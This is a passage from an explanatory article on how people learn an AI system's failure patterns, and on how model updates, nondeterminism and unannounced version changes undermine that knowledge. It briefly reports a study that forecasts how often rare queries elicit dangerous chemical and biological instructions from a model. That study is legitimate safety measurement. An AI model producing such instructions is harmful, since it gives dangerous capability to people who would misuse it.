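where α says how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A user with these priorities should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). Marvin's payoffs correspond to α = 4 and a threshold of 80%. After averaging, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

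At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. It rests on a gap of 0.013, calculated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's estimates of what people believed. At the 99% threshold, nearly the whole score comes from the questions a model got wrong, so both figures mean roughly that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it then failed. The safer reading is that GPT-4 was far more capable than Alpaca, but people were no better at predicting where it would fail.

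Each participant also revised their view after a single answer from an unnamed model, while a regular user has much more information. But experience may help less than expected. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, and they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They never fully learned what a particular system was good and bad at.

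### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

People who have no evidence about how a model will do on a question tend to judge by how hard they would find it themselves. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) calls this habit cognitive anthropomorphism, which means expecting an AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. The habit is somewhat reasonable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict how an image classifier would go wrong, but it also cites work from 2006 in which people underestimated the reliability of detectors that had missed something easy to see.

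Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested the habit on 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. For each task, they used a measure that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then converted it to a scale from 0 to 100 based on how often people expected an average person to fail.

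The models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide. But almost no model had a range of easy questions on which it made no mistakes. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on the simpler science questions. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. A model might correctly add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", or fail at that prompt but correctly answer "3913 + 92 =".

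Players of the Marvin game failed to learn error boundaries like this one, which have mistakes on both sides. Older, weaker models were easier to predict in one respect, because they failed at sums like 20 + 183 so regularly that nobody used them for addition.

Users also lost a warning sign, because later models gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where the early models had not answered the question at all. Non-answers did not become reliably more common on harder questions, where they would have been most useful.

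The models behind these results are now outdated, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that reason at length or use outside tools. The closest thing to a retest is a collection of examples, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues put online and describe as anecdotal. It includes similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024, which are themselves two years old. The examples show that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but not how common it was.

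Findings about how people judge AI should go out of date more slowly than findings about where AI fails. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, *Human Learning about AI*) found that people assume the tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI. As a result, people treat a failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the system is bad in general, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence that it is good. Either inference can be wrong, and the first can lead people to reject a system that would have helped them.

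A larger, more recent experiment complicates this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

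The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed by only about a cent depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams, too little to distinguish from chance. But participants' ratings of how much AI would help them fell more after errors on easy diagrams, as expected. The two findings are compatible if people can think less of a tool and still use it nearly as much.

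Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation. Both patterns of error were equally easy to notice, and people may not mind a tool that fails in ways a human wouldn't, as long as they can tell where it fails. This is a conjecture, because their experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, but it fits the Marvin results, in which players had no lasting trouble with a rule as arbitrary as "small circles".

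Participants' bids also changed little in response to the failures they saw. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. The bids differed by 6 cents instead of 20. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted themselves.

### Consultants with GPT-4

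The best-known field evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group on tasks that senior staff had designed to resemble the consultants' ordinary work. The "frontier" separates tasks where AI helps from tasks where it does harm. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides.

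About half the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new shoe, a task well within GPT-4's abilities. Those with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better answers than those without it.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss this when given the materials and the instructions. Of the consultants working alone, 84.5% reached the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short training in how to use it.

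The training may have made things worse, although the gap between the two groups with GPT-4 was small and could be chance. Both groups finished sooner than the consultants without GPT-4. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated the reasoning of consultants with GPT-4 as more coherent, and this held even among consultants whose recommendation was wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand task because GPT-4 failed at it, and they adjusted the task in trials until they were sure the model would fail. The result therefore shows that a capable professional can be misled on familiar work, but not how often this happens. They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and they note that a new release can succeed at any given task that an earlier one failed. A consultant who learned from the experience not to trust GPT-4 with such cases would have learned about that version, and the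 lesson might not apply to a later one.

### Expertise and feedback

The Marvin game leaves out most of the expertise that professionals bring to their work. A radiologist who doubts a system's diagnosis can look at the scan again, while a player has no way to judge whether a small circle is defective. Bansal and colleagues did this on purpose. If players could have learned to spot defects, their scores might have risen because they understood the objects better, rather than because they understood Marvin. That is a good reason, but it means the game does not measure how often experts would catch an error by checking the answer itself.

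Many of the consultants went wrong despite their expertise. But they faced only one such case with GPT-4 and did not find out during it whether the model was right, so they had no chance to learn where the model fails. Neither experiment covers the ordinary situation, in which a professional works with the same system for months and discovers some of its mistakes.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. The player who worked out the rule about small circles was still making mistakes at round 30, even with feedback after every round.

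People and AI together tended to do 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone in the studies without feedback, and 0.12 better in the studies with feedback, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The benefit of feedback appeared mainly where the AI also explained its answers. No study directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues could follow learning from case to case in just three of the studies. In those, people came to side with the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

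One experiment found no sign that teaching people how an AI assistant works helps them catch its errors. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much. In a pilot with eight people, however, the better-informed group accepted fewer bad suggestions, so a larger test is needed to confirm that the explanation did harm.

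The remaining way to learn is from experience, which accumulates slowly outside the laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that feedback teaches people less when it is noisy or late, and a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right. The player learned about small circles in 45 rounds. A doctor who sees one difficult case a week needs most of a year to see that many, and many developers will have replaced the system by then.

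## What an update does to people who had learned the old model

A user's knowledge of where a system fails is useful only until the developer changes the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* by updating Marvin, the imaginary assembly-line AI, partway through the game. Players still earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the "compute" button.

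### Updating Marvin mid-game

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the paper, sets out the design. The game ran for 150 objects. For the first half, Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed on objects with a certain pair of features, such as blue squares. At the 75th object its accuracy rose to 85%, but what happened to its errors depended on the player's group:

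- In the "same" group, Marvin's errors still followed the old rule.
- In the "compatible" group, the rule narrowed, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors.
- In the "incompatible" group, Marvin's errors followed a new rule, which covered some objects it used to get right.

The compatible update raised players' earnings. The incompatible update left players worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn where it failed. Their earnings then settled as they learned the new rule. The new rule had three features in both groups, so its length does not explain the difference.

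A doctor would probably take much longer to recover, because feedback in a clinic is slower than in the game.

### What an outdated mental model costs

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = (inputs that both versions get right) ÷ (inputs that the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails on everything the old version got right.

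Suppose the old Marvin is wrong on 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles. The new Marvin is wrong on only 15, but these are all red squares, which the old one got right. Of the 80 objects the old version got right, the new one still gets 65 right, so the compatibility score is 65/80, or about 0.81.

A player who still distrusts small circles and trusts everything else now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and presses the button for the other 20. The player earns an average of (65 × 4 − 15 × 16)/100 = 0.2 cents per object. The table compares this with other ways of playing, and with an update whose 15 errors are all on small circles.

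| What the player does | Before the update | New errors (score 0.81) | No new errors (score 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 cents | 1.0 cent | 1.0 cent |
| Follows the old rule | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Knows exactly where Marvin now fails | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

After the incompatible update, the experienced player earns less than a newcomer who accepts everything. Both lose money on the red squares, but the experienced player also wastes time checking small circles that Marvin now gets right.

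Even a player who relearns perfectly gains very little from this update. The best possible earnings rise by 0.2 cents per object, while following the old rule costs 3 cents per object compared with no update. A player who follows the old rule for k objects before switching to the new one therefore needs another 15k objects to break even. A player who took 45 objects to relearn would need 675 more. In a game with 75 objects left, a player would have to relearn within the first four to come out ahead.

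The loss is this large partly because a wrong answer costs so much. But even if a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, following the old rule would earn less after the update, 2.0 cents per object instead of 3.2.

The compatibility score treats all new errors alike, although their effect depends on what the user had learned to trust. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on the elderly. Suppose the new version makes two errors in 100 patients, both on patients the old version got right. The compatibility score is then 93/95, or about 0.98, whichever patients they are. But if ten of the 100 are elderly and both errors are among them,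 the system is now wrong about a fifth of the patients whose predictions the doctor had stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with a particular user's mental model. An update is "locally compatible" if it preserves every right answer on inputs where that user trusted the system. New errors on cases the user always checks don't count against it. This definition better reflects how an update affects that user, but a developer with thousands of customers can hardly track what each of them has learned.

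### How compatible updates are

Bansal and colleagues tested ordinary retraining by training classifiers on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000. The tasks were to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default and whether a patient would die in hospital. Every replacement was better at ranking risky cases above safe ones, but the compatibility scores, averaged over 500 runs, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Standard training compares the new model's predictions only with the right answers, so it does nothing specific to preserve the old model's successes.

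The 0.40, for a simple statistical model predicting deaths, is hard to reconcile with that improvement. If the old model was right about two-thirds of patients and the new one got 60% of those wrong, the new model would be wrong about at least 40% of all patients. The ranking measure does not translate directly into a share of right answers, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the other five scores, from 0.53 to 0.76, are probably more reliable. They also describe an unusually large change, since the new models had 25 times as much data as the barely trained ones they replaced. The released language models in Sheng and Lu's comparison scored from 0.45 to 0.97.

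Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. They ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial system that rates mammograms from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer, on 117,709 screening examinations from Norway. The newer version was better overall, with a 0.928 chance of rating a randomly chosen examination with cancer above one without, compared with 0.908 for the old version. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the newer version gave 689 the top rating of 10, and the old version gave 642. The newer version lowered the rating of only 11 of those 642, which corresponds to a compatibility score of 0.98.

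The update did much less for interval cancers, which doctors typically diagnose within two years of a negative screening. Of the 200 in the sample, the old version gave the top rating of 10 to 90, and the new version gave it to 89. Between versions, 24 cancers lost their 10 and 23 others gained one. Since 66 of the original 90 kept their 10, the compatibility score is 66/90, or 0.73. In 20 of the 24 cases that lost a 10, both radiologists had read the mammogram as normal, so the old version's rating might have been the only warning.

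Some of those lost ratings may have been right only by chance, since both versions give a 10 to about one examination in ten and some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram. The radiologists also made their decisions without either version, so the comparison shows how the ratings changed but not how anyone would have responded to them. But the rating can determine how many radiologists read a mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Larsen and colleagues cite, two radiologists read the examinations rated 10 and one read the rest.

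### Changed explanations, unchanged advice

An update can also change the reasons a system gives while its answers stay the same. Wang and Yin (2023) isolated this effect in *Watch Out for Updates*. Online workers judged 30 cases with the help of a simple statistical model, which highlighted the two features that had contributed most to each prediction. After 15 cases, the researchers announced an update and had the participants wait while it supposedly finished. Everyone then received the same recommendations on the same new cases, but the highlighted features followed the old pattern for some participants and changed partly or almost completely for others.

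Wang and Yin ran the experiment once with mushrooms that might be poisonous, a subject most participants knew little about, and twice with loans that might default. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 361 people in the mushroom version and 394 and 412 in the loan versions. In one loan version, the old model highlighted features that people considered irrelevant, such as the month the lender issued the loan, and the update replaced them with sensible ones, such as income. The other loan version did the reverse.

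People could detect the changes, particularly if they had understood the old model well enough to answer three questions about it correctly. With mushrooms, their trust did not reliably change. With loans, stated trust rose by 0.27 standard deviations when the explanations changed almost completely towards sensible features, and fell by 0.20 when they changed towards irrelevant ones, but neither shift was quite distinguishable from zero. Among people who had answered all three questions correctly, trust rose or fell by about 0.52 standard deviations, and both shifts were distinguishable from zero. Satisfaction changed in the same directions, and more clearly.

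People did not reliably change how often they accepted the model's advice in any version of the experiment. Those who said they trusted the updated model less still agreed with it about as often. Their continued agreement was arguably sensible, because the new model gave the same answers on these cases as the old one would have. But participants could not have known this, and they were not told whether any answer was right. The measure of acceptance was also rather blunt, since it counted every final answer that matched the model's, including those the person would have given anyway.

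Wang and Yin also found that the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they thought the model had become. They suggest this is because people expect updates to be improvements, just as they expect a new generation of any product to be better than the last. A user with this expectation may see the disappearance of a familiar pattern as a sign that the model has improved.

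### Which version to believe

The doctor in Hatherley's example, who got diagnosis x before an update and y from the same findings afterwards, cannot safely assume that the newer diagnosis is right. Retraining can make a system worse overall, and a version that is better overall can still be wrong about this patient. Hatherley nevertheless expects some users to trust the newest version, out of mental exhaustion or because they assume that it must be the best.

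Software can highlight the parts of a scan that mattered most for diagnosis y, but that explains only the current version's answer. The doctor still needs to know why the same findings no longer produce x. Hatherley therefore treats update opacity as a separate problem from the general difficulty of seeing why a network gives an answer.

Copies of a system at different hospitals raise the same question, and it is harder to answer because no copy is newer in any useful sense. Even identical copies may produce different outputs if the machines supplying their images run different software. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 26 mammography machines over 14 years and found between two and six versions of the machines' software in use at any one time. The audit links one of these versions to a large rise, reported in an earlier study by de Vries, in the number of women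 called back for further tests. A hospital might blame the AI for a change that began in the mammography machine.

Another possible answer is to follow whichever version has the better record. Defenders of "computational reliabilism" hold that a person is justified in believing a computer's result if the system that produced it is reliable. Hatherley objects that reliability depends on the group in which it is measured. A system may do better across the whole population but worse in the local community or for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one measurement over another. Hatherley is discussing the choice between a doctor and a machine, but the point applies equally to two versions of the same machine.

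People who care mainly about overall accuracy have a good argument for trusting a more accurate new version when it disagrees with the old one. When two versions are tested on the same patients, any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases that only one of them gets right. If the new version is more accurate, it must therefore be right more often than the old one where they disagree, so a doctor who knows nothing else about the patient should favour its answer.

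How strongly the doctor should favour the new version depends on how many of its errors are new. In the update from 90 right diagnoses in 100 to 92, if the new version makes no new errors, there are two patients whom only one version gets right, and the new version is right about both. If all eight of its errors are new, there are 18 such patients, and it is right about ten of them, or 56%. The developer would report the same two-point gain in both cases. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting an answer makes sense only if it is at least 80% likely to be right, so the doctor should accept y in the first case and order another test in the second. Overall accuracy is enough to decide which version to favour, but the doctor needs the compatibility score to decide whether to check.

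The reply works best for people who accept every answer and for software that acts on the outputs automatically. They have no mental model to lose, and in the Marvin example they gain a full cent per object. It also works for the many users who never learned the old error boundary. Hatherley answers that the performance of the person and the system together matters more than that of the system alone, and the mid-game experiment supports this for users who had learned when to rely on the system. But those users' earnings recovered, so the argument is strongest when updates come faster than people can relearn.

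Hatherley also considers the objection that this is a double standard, since human experts and medical guidelines also change, often without clear explanation. Hatherley agrees that those changes do harm too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the advice on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful. But a colleague can explain a change of mind, learning a little more rarely changes a colleague's judgment dramatically, and one colleague affects far fewer patients than a system used in many hospitals. The difference in ability to explain is smaller for chat assistants, which readily offer a reason when their advice changes. However, the new version did not produce the old answer, so its explanation of the change may be only a guess.

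### Users after real version changes

Outside the laboratory, some changes are almost invisible. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same prompts to Mistral's chatbot twice a day for 30 days. On the fifteenth day, Mistral moved the account to a new version of the product, and the most visible sign was a new name for the incognito mode. The chatbot's scores and stated confidence fell that day and stayed lower. For five of the eight quantities measured, the daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. Someone who had asked only once before the switch and once after it could easily have mistaken the difference for random variation.

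With enough use, people can sometimes detect a weaker model without being told. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind trial at Google in September 2025 with 29,000 active users. Some got a version of Gemini that Google had fine-tuned for its own engineers, and the rest got the ordinary one. People with the ordinary version complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways around the experiment to get the fine-tuned one back. They were right, by Google's measures. But noticing a general decline is easier than knowing which answers have become unreliable.

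Users may also have to relearn how to word their requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the wording of requests in public chat logs and found that most users settled into fixed habits within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording changed about as much as a beginner's does from one session to the next. This is consistent with people treating a new model as something to learn afresh. But these users chose to switch, so they may have been in the mood to experiment, and the logs do not show whether the new wording worked better.

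OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users no such choice in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest that followed under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some users described spending a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks, refining their prompts and building workflows around its particular outputs. One of them did not care whether the new model was smarter. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work over.

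Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o and concluded that a model's technical successor does not necessarily replace it for its users. The people who posted were self-selected, so studies of them show what users can lose but not how many lose it. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025) looked at comments about changes of GPT model more generally. Only 2.23% of those comments explicitly described disappointed expectations, and average sentiment fell slightly after GPT-5 came out.

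Reactions also vary a good deal between releases. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared Reddit posts from before and after model releases, using a collection of 668,063 posts. Around Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. OpenAI's releases made little difference on average, although GPT-5 provoked a backlash and opinion recovered around GPT-5.1. Some updates seem to go smoothly. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports that when a design platform switched to a newer model, server errors fell from 1.3% to 0.3% and users exported more of their designs, though traffic and season may account for part of that.

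Posts and exports show whether people like a new version, but not whether they still know when to rely on it. Checking that would require comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions, which is no longer fully possible for GPT-4o. Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew the last version from its programming interface in February 2026 without releasing a fixed copy. The most recent fixed copy available dates from November 2024, before many of the changes that users were arguing about.

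## Finding rare failures and reproducing them later

To compare two versions of a system, a developer needs inputs on which they might fail. If a failure happens once in several thousand uses, the developer may have no example of it before release and may be unable to reproduce it afterwards.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a hospital tries its diagnostic system on 1,000 past patients and finds no wrong diagnoses. If the system fails on a random patient with probability p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000, and for n clean trials it is about 3/n. A product with the same test record that is used a million times a day could fail 3,000 times daily or never fail, since both are consistent with the test results.

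Tests on a random sample can easily miss edge cases. If one patient in 10,000 has a particular pair of diseases, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of including none with that pair. The system could be wrong about every such patient and still pass the test.

An update weakens even this evidence, because the hospital gathered it on a different model. Some of it carries over if the two versions rarely disagree. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where their outputs differ, so its failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of changed outputs. If an update changes 1% of diagnoses, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1.3%, or from 3,000 possible failures in a million uses to 13,000. The hospital can measure the share of changed outputs without knowing the right diagnoses, but it needs access to both versions. Cursor shipped new versions of Composer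 as often as every five hours. Without that comparison, it would need 1,000 new trials without a failure to establish the same 0.3% bound for each version.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model can fail on a query once and handle it correctly the next time, so a test that runs each query once will usually miss a query that fails one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts failures that a small test would not show. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one output shows the unwanted behaviour, and studies how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

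Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose k is about 0.3, which halves −log Q(n) with every tenfold increase in n. If the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, the formula predicts one in 100 for the riskiest in 10,000 and one in ten for the riskiest in 100,000. A test that ran 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

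The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and checked them against larger samples. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

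In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. Their predictions of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

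Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users start asking for new things. The method also needs an automatic way to recognise failures, and a named chemical is easier to detect than a subtly wrong diagnosis. The fitted constants describe one version of a model, so the developer has to measure the probabilities again after an update.

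### What it takes to replay a failure

Once a failure has happened, an investigator who wants to run it again needs:

- the exact input, including attached files and every earlier message in the conversation;
- the hidden context, such as the system prompt, memory, retrieved documents, results from tools, and settings like reasoning effort;
- the model version, meaning the actual weights and not only the name;
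- the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices between possible next words;
- the serving conditions, including the chips, the software and the other requests that the server was processing.

A user who encounters a failure usually has only the input. The provider controls everything else needed to reproduce the failure, but may not have recorded all of it and may be unable to read the input. When users complained about Claude in August 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protected users, but kept the engineers from examining the failures they were trying to reproduce.

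### Different answers at temperature zero

Investigators can try to avoid the problem of the seed by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. At zero, the software picks that token, so the same input should always produce the same answer, but it often doesn't.

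Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. For speed, serving software splits up the model's long sums differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A user's answer can therefore change because of other people's requests, even though the server would give identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests again.

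The calculations that produce a language model's answer are normally written to add up their parts in a fixed order. For this reason, Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish their work is not what makes failures hard to reproduce, although it is a common explanation.

The differences in rounding are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference like this can change the rest of the answer.

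When Thinking Machines made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the code was not fully optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies caching, which reuses earlier calculations, as another source of variation in SGLang, a program for serving models. Two separate training runs in SGLang's deterministic mode produced identical curves. Providers can therefore make results repeatable, but they have to accept slower processing, and users of a closed service cannot switch this on themselves.

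### How many replays are enough

An investigator who cannot recreate every condition has to rely on repeated runs. If a failure occurs one time in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that ten replays will all succeed, which would wrongly suggest that the user's report was mistaken.

Checking a repair takes longer. If a failure occurs one time in 10 and a fix did nothing, there is still a 5.2% chance of 28 clean replays in a row and a 4.7% chance of 29. An investigator therefore needs 29 clean replays in a row before the fix is credible at the usual 5% level. For a failure that occurs one time in 100, the investigator needs 299.

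Even 29 clean runs do not show that the failure has gone, because a fix that only halved the failure rate, from 10% to 5%, would produce 29 clean runs 23% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the replays are independent. If they all go to the same server within a few minutes, and the failure depends on the server or its load, they might all fail or all succeed. An investigator would do better to spread the replays over different times of day.

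### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The investigator also needs to know whether the model has changed since the failure. In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it by comparing versions from March and June. The first version of the paper tested whether the models could identify which of 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

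Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always called these prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that neither version could test for primes. They distinguish a model's capability, which comes from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change cheaply and often.

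Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called about 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so its score was close to what it would have got by always answering "no". (The paper gives the total as 99.7%, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7%.)

If the March version again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have identified about 70% of the composites. Always answering "yes" would have identified none. But the March version could have identified most of those composites from the last digit alone, because Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such numbers, which probably explains why they found almost no ability.

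The prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. The June version mostly did not follow it, and its answers on the primes task averaged four characters, down from 638. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on counting the "happy numbers" in a range, which requires repeatedly squaring a number's digits and adding the squares. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on both tasks, with and without the instruction to reason.

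| Task | Instruction to reason | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Primes | No | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers | Yes | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers | No | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction to write out the steps, the June version was slightly better than the March one at counting happy numbers. Most of the decline came from the June version no longer writing out the steps when asked, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that behaviour had changed more than ability. But they also stress that a change in behaviour can still break users' prompts and software. Someone who had learned to get reliable answers by asking for the steps could no longer do so.

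### Detecting an unannounced change

OpenAI had labelled those two versions and offered both at once, so Chen and colleagues could compare them directly. An outsider who suspects an unannounced change can only compare answers collected before and after it, and answers vary even when the model stays the same.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample statistical problem. The user sends the same prompts to two sources, such as a provider's service today and last month, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The sources differ if answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a real change 77.4% of the time.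 The changes included watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers, and its size was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on programming problems.

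Their test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. Because interference spreads the effects of fine-tuning to unrelated prompts, the auditor doesn't need to guess what the provider changed.

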